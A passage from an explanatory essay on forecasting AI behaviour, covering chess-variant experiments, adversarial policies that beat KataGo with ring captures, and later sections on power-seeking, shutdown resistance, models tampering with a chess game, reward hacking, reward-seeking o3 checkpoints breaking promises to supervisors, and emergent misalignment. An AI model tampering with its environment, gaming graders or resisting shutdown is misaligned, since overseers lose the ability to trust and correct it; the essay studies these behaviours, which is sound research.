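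The effect of banning castling also varied between openings. White's wins against Alekhine's Defence, where Black attacks the king's pawn with a knight on the first move, rose from 204 to 444 per thousand games. Against the Dutch Defence, where Black answers the queen's pawn by moving the f-pawn two squares, they rose only from 218 to 221. In these opening tests AlphaZero always played its top choice, and the games differed only through small timing effects in the search, so each set of a thousand games mostly measures a single main line of the opening.

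Tomašev and colleagues conclude that variants with more decisive games tend to have fewer plausible openings, perhaps because they demand more precise play. But Semi-torpedo has many decisive games and a wide choice of openings, and No-castling (10) has few decisive games and a narrow choice. Across all ten sets of rules, the rank correlation between decisiveness and narrowness of opening choice is only about 0.5, which could easily be chance.

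### What the games cannot settle

All the reasoning about direction appeared in the same paper as the results, so we can't tell which arguments the researchers would have backed beforehand. They may have left out others that failed. Kramnik's surprise about stalemate is valuable because people rarely publish expectations that seem to have been wrong.

The judgements of style are his alone, and he made them after seeing the games. He was also publicly promoting No-castling. Another grandmaster might have described the same games as less dynamic, or found Pawn-sideways easier to understand.

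The researchers also had no independent programs to test the new ones against. They assumed that the same training would produce similar strength under every set of rules. That is reasonable for small rule changes, but the comparison between variants depends heavily on it. In classical chess, raising the thinking time from a second to a minute cut decisive games by 9.7 percentage points. In the fast games, only Torpedo differed from classical chess by that much. If training had worked less well for Semi-torpedo, for example, the extra mistakes could account for some of its extra wins. The published probabilities allow for luck in the games but not for the possibility that training worked poorly for one variant.

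### A registered version

A proper test would collect the forecasts first. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. They publish the new rules, the training method, the thinking time and the number of games.
2. Chess masters, programmers and other volunteers give probabilities for precisely worded outcomes, with their reasons, and an independent archive stores the forecasts.
3. The researchers train several programs for each variant from different random starts. They also ask another team to build its own, so that each program has an outside opponent.
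4. They score every forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

Questions about style need a measurement too. "Bolder play" could be measured by the number of pawns that cross the middle of the board in the first twenty moves. If no measurement is suitable, several grandmasters could judge games without knowing the forecasts.

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which *Predicating Predictivity*, an essay on scoring rules and chess, sets out for questions with several possible answers. If the forecaster gives answer *j* a probability qⱼ, and answer *r* turns out to be correct, then

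B = (1 − qᵣ)² + the sum of qⱼ² over all the other answers

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 2.

Suppose the question is how Stalemate=win will change the share of draws in the fast games. The possible answers are a fall of at least one percentage point, a change of less than one point, and a rise of at least one point. A forecaster gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. Draws actually fell by 2.1 points, so the score is

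0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14

Someone who gave each answer a one-third chance would score 0.67. But in the slow games draws fell by only 0.8 points, so the second answer is correct. The earlier forecast, which gave that answer a 20% chance, would then score 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 1.14. The researchers therefore have to fix the thinking time and the thresholds in advance. They would also need more than 1,000 slow games, because luck alone typically shifts the difference between two samples of that size by about 0.7 points.

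Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the forecaster believes the three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, reporting those numbers gives an expected score of 0.46. Claiming to be certain of the first answer would give a score of 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, for a worse expected score of 0.6.

A forecaster gains little by backing two opposite arguments equally. For No-castling, probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45% would score about 0.52 on the fast games, only slightly better than giving each answer a probability of one third.

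Scores are comparable only between people who answer the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. A weather forecaster in Las Vegas can be right about 90% of the time by never predicting rain, and anyone who knew classical chess could have predicted that longer thinking would lead to more draws. A test should therefore also compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing changes.

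Nine variants are too few to separate forecasting skill from luck, especially when two are as alike as Torpedo and Semi-torpedo. Combining rule changes would give forecasters more questions. Tomašev and colleagues show one game that combines Torpedo with No-castling and describe it as highly tactical, but they don't give a draw rate for the combination. At the fast speed, Torpedo raised the share of decisive games by 16.3 percentage points and No-castling raised it by 3.8. Adding both increases to the baseline gives an estimate of about 32% decisive games for the combination. A forecaster who understands how the two rules interact should be able to make a more accurate estimate.

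## Blind spots that weaker players can exploit

A program can beat almost everyone and still lose to a player who knows one kind of position the program misjudges. People found several such weaknesses long before AlphaGo, and most of them follow from how the programs search.

### Weaknesses people already knew about

A chess program that stops its search at a fixed depth does not evaluate what happens beyond that depth. Hans Berliner, the former correspondence champion, described one consequence in 1973 and called it the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches two moves ahead for each side and its knight is trapped. The opponent can attack the knight on one move and capture it on the next, so the search finds a loss of 3 points. If the program first pushes a pawn that the opponent has to take, the knight is captured a move later, outside the search. The program counts a loss of only 1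 point and gives up the pawn. The knight is still trapped, so the program may give up another pawn on the next turn.

Programmers reduce this problem by searching further along lines with captures and checks. That doesn't help in a blocked position, where the pawns lock together across the board and no piece can get through. Such a game is a draw even if one side has an extra rook. A person can see this from the pawns, but a traditional engine searches twenty moves of shuffling, adds up the material and reports an advantage. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura used this weakness to beat Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, in a three-minute game. He blocked the position and waited. Rybka, which was ahead in material, broke the blockade to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, and Nakamura won after 271 moves.

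Monte Carlo programs for Go had trouble with capturing races. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. In a race, two groups surround each other and the player who fills the other's liberties first wins. If Black has five liberties, White has four, and Black moves first, Black wins by filling one of White's liberties each turn. But if a random playout fills the nine points in random order, Black wins only when the last point left is one of Black's five, which happens 5/9 (56%) of the time. A certain win therefore looks little better than an even fight. The search tree can correct this, but it has to follow the race for seven moves. Either player can also interrupt the race with a threat elsewhere, and every order of moves needs its own branch.

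Random playouts are also inaccurate in seki, a standoff in which two groups share their last liberties and whoever fills one first loses their group. Good players leave these liberties empty, but a random playout eventually fills one. In 2013 the computer scientists Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller listed seki and simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of Monte Carlo programs, and anyone who understood playouts could have predicted both.

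### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's judgement came mostly from its networks, so nobody could find its weaknesses by reading the code. At move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79, when its value network put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87.

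According to *Wired*, AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of about one in ten thousand, the same as it gave its own move 37. As in the example for move 37, the search may need thousands of visits before it tries such a move, so AlphaGo had probably examined it very little. But AlphaGo could search the new position after Lee played, and it still chose the wrong reply, so its value network must also have misevaluated the fight that followed.

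KataGo later made similar errors. In the forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), a player showed a position in which KataGo rated White 30 to 50 points ahead although Black could kill a large white group. The evaluation reversed only when the player continued the game to the end. A commenter who appears to be KataGo's developer, David Wu, replied that the search's ability to fix a network's wrong judgement is "surprisingly limited". He added that people change their judgement during a game as they read out the moves.

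One loss does not show that an opponent has a reliable way to win. Lee lost the fifth game, and KataGo made its error in a game against itself.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Write u(π, σ) for the average result of policy π against opponent σ, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v* for the result of perfect play. Then

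e(π) = v* − min u(π, σ)

where the minimum is over all possible opponents. If the players take each colour equally often, v* is 0. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

Nobody can compute a Go program's lowest average result over all possible opponents, but its average result against any one opponent gives a lower bound on its exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a program that loses 97.3% of its games to an opponent has an average result of 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, so its exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

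A perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time too, so high exploitability alone is not surprising. A more interesting case is an opponent that takes little compute to find and otherwise plays badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

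However strong a program is in self-play, it can still be highly exploitable. Suppose a mistake changes the result of one self-play game in 1,000. Correcting it would raise the program's score against its old version by at most 0.1 percentage points, or less than one Elo point. But an opponent who could bring about the same position in every game would win every game. Self-play therefore creates almost no training pressure to correct the mistake, and the mistake barely affects the program's rating.

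Before the experiment, there were theoretical arguments both for and against expecting a superhuman policy to be exploitable. Wang and colleagues explain that some idealised forms of self-play provably approach unexploitable play, but ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that in real games such as Go these cycles become rarer as skill increases. In the same year, Gleave and colleagues had trained adversarial policies that beat simulated robots, but the robots were below human level, so more skilled policies might have resisted such attacks.

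### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network of the time so that it could not learn, then trained an adversary against it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in these games. Its tree search used the usual formula on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it sampled a move from KataGo's policy network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The researchers needed to run KataGo but not to see its weights.

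A random player loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The adversary therefore trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, or to versions with more search, whenever it was winning often enough.

The first successful adversary exploited KataGo's passing. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the territory KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones as dead, but the computer rules treat every stone on the board as alive, so KataGo got no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

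Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo therefore lost by its own objective, so the loss can't be dismissed as a technicality that arose because it was playing by human conventions. But the attack is weak evidence of how well KataGo understands the game. It was also easy to stop. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

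They trained a new adversary against the defended program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search. Its results against the ordinary KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits a move, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
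|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which is substantial but much less than training a stronger Go player by the same method would take.

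In most of its losses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. More search helped in some positions but not others. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to save the game with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary had also learned to set its trap earlier. KataGo made its decisive mistake about six moves before the capture on average against an older adversary, and about eight moves before in losses at ten million visits.

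The same adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but it had never trained against either program, and its search modeled both as KataGo. Amateurs can beat this adversary. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, includes a convincing win by Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. The Elo formula would rate the adversary far higher than an amateur, because a 3.5% score puts a player about 580 points below the opponent, and 580 points below a superhuman program would still be a strong professional level.

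### People using the same method

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS server, which ran KataGo. He also won while giving it nine stones, a head start of about 116 points by the values given earlier. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

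His method had three steps:

1. Place a small group where the program will want to surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring loosely from outside.
3. Make the capture unavoidable before the program starts to defend.

Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. One contributor to the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* made KataGo lose a big group but still lost the game because he had neglected the rest of the board. Another beat a version limited to 50 playouts a move. A mid-level amateur reported a success around the end of 2022, according to *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek. These reports are informal, and the 50-playout bot was weak by KataGo's standards. Pelrine's results are much stronger evidence that people can learn the attack.

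Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Despite the attack, KataGo would still beat practically any professional who played a normal game.

### Why a ring of stones

KataGo at the time used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggests in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that such a network learns to count liberties by passing totals along a group. In a line of twenty stones with one liberty each, each stone adds its own liberty to the total from the left and passes the sum to the right, so the total reaches 20 at the end of the line. If the line closes into a ring, the counting continues, and after 40 steps the total at each stone is 40. The network would then evaluate the ring as safe when it is about to be captured.

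A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so self-play rarely penalizes the simpler method. Small rings around a single point are common, and the network handles them well.

The best evidence for the idea is that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared when Wu edited positions to cut the ring but keep the inner group surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another copy of AlphaZero's method) misjudged rings in the same way. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a ring and the same shape with one stone changed produced clearly different activity in a few parts of one layer. This shows where the network responds to rings but does not confirm that it double-counts.

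### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many taken from the adversary's games. The original adversary hardly ever won against the improved network of May 2023. The researchers then trained the adversary further, using about half the computing power of its first run, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

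Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's repair over a longer period, along with two other defences. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though that network had trained on rings for over twice as long. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to the training games, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

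They also found a gift attack that used no ring. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. Go's superko rule forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, and the adversary had arranged the stones so that the rule blocked KataGo's recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then came back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu said the network's predictions in these positions did not change at all when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never matters, so he thinks the network learned to ignore it, much as it had learned to count liberties without allowing for rings.

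For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every attack it had seen. But the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computing power as the final KataGo had used in total, beat it in 90% of games, and in 42% even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

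A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing power as the program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. The defence made some attacks harder, but the researchers could still find one that worked. All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked rings, which differed in size, position and inner stones in ways a person would find minor.

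Wu's explanation is that there are too many kinds of ring. A ring may be large or small and may or may not have an eye (an enclosed space), the group inside may be alive or dead, and either side may have more liberties. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. KataGo does not seem to apply what it learned from those races to rings.

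The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. Beforehand, Wu said he had "genuinely no idea" whether this would help, while Gwern, a writer on AI, suspected that convolution caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program that reached top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings, and Gwern conceded that he had probably been wrong.

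This result rules out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because a program whose opponent is always equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may never explore such positions. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. A modified version of Wu's double-counting idea could also be right, since a transformer might learn a similar shortcut from the same kind of games.

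KataGo's first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the project started moving its self-play to them in late August. In September its developers reported that training was going well, but that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems. The project's update log contains no results against ring attacks. The new networks are stronger than the old ones in ordinary play, but that is poor evidence of how well they handle rings. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives no reason to assume that changing the network has solved the problem.

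### What people had foreseen

In late 2019, Jane Street's article on KataGo listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of superhuman programs, and noted that people sometimes handled them better than the programs did. A ring of stones fits this description, although the article does not mention one.

Wu had known about rings specifically. He wrote in early 2023 that he had tested several programs when the weakness "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread from about the same time, he compared it to the programs' long-known trouble with ladders, chases that run diagonally across the board. Wu wrote these recollections after the attack, but he names the programs he tested, which makes his account more credible than a general claim to have expected trouble. Wang and colleagues say they did not know of the weakness until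 their adversary found it.

The attack's reliability was much less expected. Wang and colleagues write that nobody knew one could exploit rings consistently, and Wu called their adversary the first program built to play for such positions. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. Lee Sedol went further when he retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) contrasts his remark with Pelrine's wins. Someone who knew of the weakness in 2021 might reasonably have considered it unimportant, because rings hardly ever occurred and it was not obvious that a weak player could force a strong program to make one.

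Opinions were mixed on whether training could fix the weakness. As the first ring positions went into KataGo's training, a contributor to the *Potential rank inflation* thread hoped that the network could learn each weakness in turn until no obvious ones remained. The hope had some basis, because KataGo had already overcome most of its trouble with ladders, with the help of hand-written code. Wu was more cautious in early 2023, writing that the newest network had improved mainly in positions close to the capture and was probably "still quite exploitable" by someone who set the trap much earlier. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions over the following months. It did spread, but adversaries were still beating KataGo with rings in 2024.

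## What the record implies for predicting advanced agents

Before AlphaZero played its first game, a forecaster could write down its objective, list its legal moves and read how DeepMind would train it. Most advanced AI agents now run on large language models. Companies first train these models to continue text and then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The resulting agent can write code, run commands and search the web. Nobody can state its goal with the same confidence or list everything it might do. A forecaster can still start from the agent's presumed goal, its environment or its training, but can infer less from each than in chess.

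### Starting from the goal

If we know what an agent wants and that it is good at getting it, we can predict some of the steps it will take as well as the result. This is possible because the same steps are useful for many different goals, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it is capable and wants to win, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to protect its goal, because a future version that wanted something else would win fewer games. Omohundro predicted that such a robot would resist shutdown and seek resources unless its designers took special precautions.

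In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can give the three outcomes random values from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so the right path is better for two thirds of possible goals. If the room offered 99 outcomes, the right path would be better for 99% of possible goals.

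Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left path has a power of 1/2 and the room 2/3. Shutdown resembles the left path because it leaves the agent with few options.

The proof assumes that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, an assumption Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed in 2022. The proof also counts all possible goals, which is a bigger problem because training does not pick a goal at random.

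The closest parallel in chess is mobility, because having more legal moves helps a player with almost any plan. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed how to program a computer to play chess, and he valued each extra legal move at a tenth of a pawn. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to track mobility, although nobody had programmed it to count moves. Shannon's judgement therefore held up for a program that appeared 67 years later and used none of his formula.

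The games also show how the forecast that an agent will seek power can fail. In the queen endgame, moving the queen to c7 stalemates Black and turns a win into a draw. In losing chess, extra pieces are a disadvantage. AlphaGo gave away points it did not need, because its objective put no value on a larger win. An agent gathers options or resources only as far as its goal rewards them. Like a table of piece values, the forecast can therefore be right on average but wrong in a particular case.

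A more serious objection is that the argument starts from a known goal. DeepMind specified AlphaZero's objective as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A language model's goals, if it has any, come from its training, and different goals can fit the same training equally well. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end because it had learned to go right.

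Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals depend on the order of training. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of many of them to reach a different one. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but Elo ratings based on some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

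Agents often did not pursue the goal they had learned last. They usually gave more weight to an object's shape than to its colour, and preferences for features of the first goal persisted through the second stage of training. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a model with a few variables that predicted these preferences well from the training history alone. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict a learned goal, but needs the whole training history, and these agents were far simpler than a language model.

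For language models, the essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest reward in training:

| What drives the agent | Why it scores well in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something close to it | It does whatever the scoring favours | It may keep following local incentives |
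| A long-term goal of its own | High scores keep it in use, which serves the goal | It tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrower motives and habits | Each one works in some of the tasks | It depends on the mixture |

Training based only on reward cannot separate these three, just as the objective cannot separate d8 from d1 in the queen endgame. Instrumental convergence gives a clear prediction only for an agent with a long-term goal. According to the essay, training probably won't reach the highest possible reward, because current models still behave much as their earlier training on text taught them to. Some models never try certain ways of cheating during training, so reward cannot reinforce those methods.

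### Starting from the environment

In a closed environment, a forecaster can rule out most behaviour without knowing the agent's goal. A chess program can play only legal moves, however strong it is. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable within the game but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not physically disturb the board.

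An agent can surprise people in this way without being smarter than they are. It may just search among options that people find hard to think about. Prediction is hardest when the agent knows relevant facts that people don't. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. That person could understand cooling a house with river water, but could not tell from the sketch that the machine would work. This problem is rare in chess. The grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's bishop move to g5, for example, already knew every rule the move depended on.

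A program can surprise people even when the rules are fixed. Dharna and colleagues recount that in 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champion players partly by making aggressive "overbets", which top players did not use at the time. Anyone could have listed those bets beforehand, because the rules allowed them. The players had misjudged how good the bets were, as Go professionals had misjudged the early 3-3 invasion.

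In a 2025 experiment, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, unexpectedly tampered with the game instead of trying to win on the board. Older language models did this only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

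AlphaZero could not have tampered with its game, because its only actions were chess moves and it knew nothing about computers. Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would resist shutdown therefore did not apply to the best chess programs of the next decade, even though they were extremely good at pursuing a win. The 2025 models were weaker at chess but had a wider choice of actions and knew how computers work. They came closer to the behavior he described, although tampering with one game is a long way from resisting shutdown.

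The August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, a program playing a video game sought out an in-game hallucinogenic drug, which let it fake success. In others, systems got around human oversight of physical tasks or designed quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. The same tendency to try approaches people overlook can therefore lead to discoveries or to cheating.

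The researchers themselves told 16 of these stories for the first time, so the details are more reliable than those in anecdotes that have been retold many times. But the collection cannot show how often AI systems surprise people, because its editors were looking for surprises. For every story, there may be hundreds of training runs in which nothing odd happened.

People had predicted the general pattern. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues gave many examples from programs that imitate evolution. Someone who had read both could reasonably have expected later systems to find loopholes, but could not have predicted which ones. That expectation still holds. The 2026 conference paper *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports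 that language models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that recent frontier models still cheat at tasks and that some of the cheating has caused real incidents.

Developers can try to close the environment again by limiting an agent's tools and network access. This makes some predictions easy, since an agent without a connection cannot send an email. But the limits are usually software too, and software can have flaws its developers do not know about. In several of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, a program did something its developers thought its environment made impossible. So a list of what an agent is supposed to be able to do is less reliable than a list of legal chess moves.

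### Starting from the training process

If the goal is uncertain and the environment is open, a forecaster can look at what training rewards. Apollo Research, which is known for testing models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it was prioritising the study of training over such tests because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

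The strongest case for this approach comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a language model that first learned from examples of good answers and then went through reinforcement learning. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model wrote a group of answers to the same prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour would become:

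dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The gap g is the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus that of answers without it, in standard deviations. The product κη measures how fast the model learns under the training method, and t counts training batches. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative.

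For a given advantage in reward, the log-odds of a behaviour change in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the share of answers that show it. This product is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of the answers and 0.0099 for one in 1% of them, so the log-odds of the common behaviour change about 25 times as fast. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread. Similarly, KataGo's trouble with rings persisted because rings rarely arise in self-play.

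The researchers measured π and g before reinforcement learning began and estimated κη from one completed run. A matching equation for the reward predicted how much each part of it would rise in 318 runs. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the results, which corresponds to about 62% of the variation. A simpler forecast, based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46, or about 21% of the variation. The behaviour equation also predicted whether bad habits would spread or shrink under different rewards, and Reflection AI used such forecasts to suppress rigid templates and needless formatting.

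Researchers can also extrapolate from the early part of a training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, in 13 models, one dominant direction of change in the parameters accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that the change along it was nearly linear over time. Like the Elo trends in Hex, this pattern helps to forecast ability but does little to predict which habits will come with it.

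Both methods have a weakness. To use the equation, a forecaster must first think of a behaviour and measure it. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks in which it had to ask users for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, which the researchers called concerning and had to correct with penalties. An early version of its helpfulness training raised scores at first, but they collapsed as the model learned to exploit the program that graded it. The team could predict how some behaviours would change but did not foresee others in the same project.

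### Traits that nobody rewarded

The needless questions are an example of a trait that spreads even though the reward doesn't target it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this in a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice sums with a hint from the user, such as a remark that someone else had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

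A model that cannot do the sum and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the hints are right half the time, following them doubles its score. A forecaster who knew how often the hints were right could therefore have predicted that the model would learn to follow them, although nobody rewarded agreement directly. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint, including the wrong ones.

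To track the change, Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off the answers, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of it in one answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of the answers follow the hint, and one step multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is then 0.05, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 55%. The equation closely matched the changes the researchers measured. But it explains a change more than it predicts one, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the step. The Reflection AI forecast needed only measurements from the start.

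The trait that worries safety researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will score highly and does that. Researchers disagreed about whether training would produce this trait well before anyone measured it. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued that ordinary training methods could lead powerful models to pursue reward even against their developers' wishes. The same year, Turner argued that a model can learn to do what reward reinforces without having reward as a goal.

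In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other learned the reverse. Both then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

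An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

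For this training run, the results support Cotra's expectation more than a forecast that models would just acquire useful habits. They do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller attempt to repeat the experiment, found no effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, but its result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

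Differences in training might explain the conflicting results. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework likewise predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, if total compute stays the same.

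Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100,000 attempts in training, split evenly among ten kinds of task. Training can then reinforce a habit that is useful in only one kind during 10,000 of those attempts. With 1,000 kinds, that number falls to 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, so training can reinforce that strategy in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. The o3 results do not test this prediction, because the versions came from different points in one run. A proper test would train several copies of a model for the same length of time, each on a different number of kinds of task.

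### A result that researchers did not expect

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The training examples contained only such code. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

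Before publication, other researchers rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, which included the real ones. They rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than most reports of surprise about AlphaGo or AlphaZero, because the researchers answered before they knew which results were real. However, they did not give probabilities, which a registered forecast like the one proposed for the chess variants would require.

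The survey shows that even an expert may be able to predict little from a description of the training. The researchers knew that the model was learning to imitate the examples, but they misjudged how broadly it would generalize from them. AlphaZero required less of this kind of judgement because it trained on the same game it later played.

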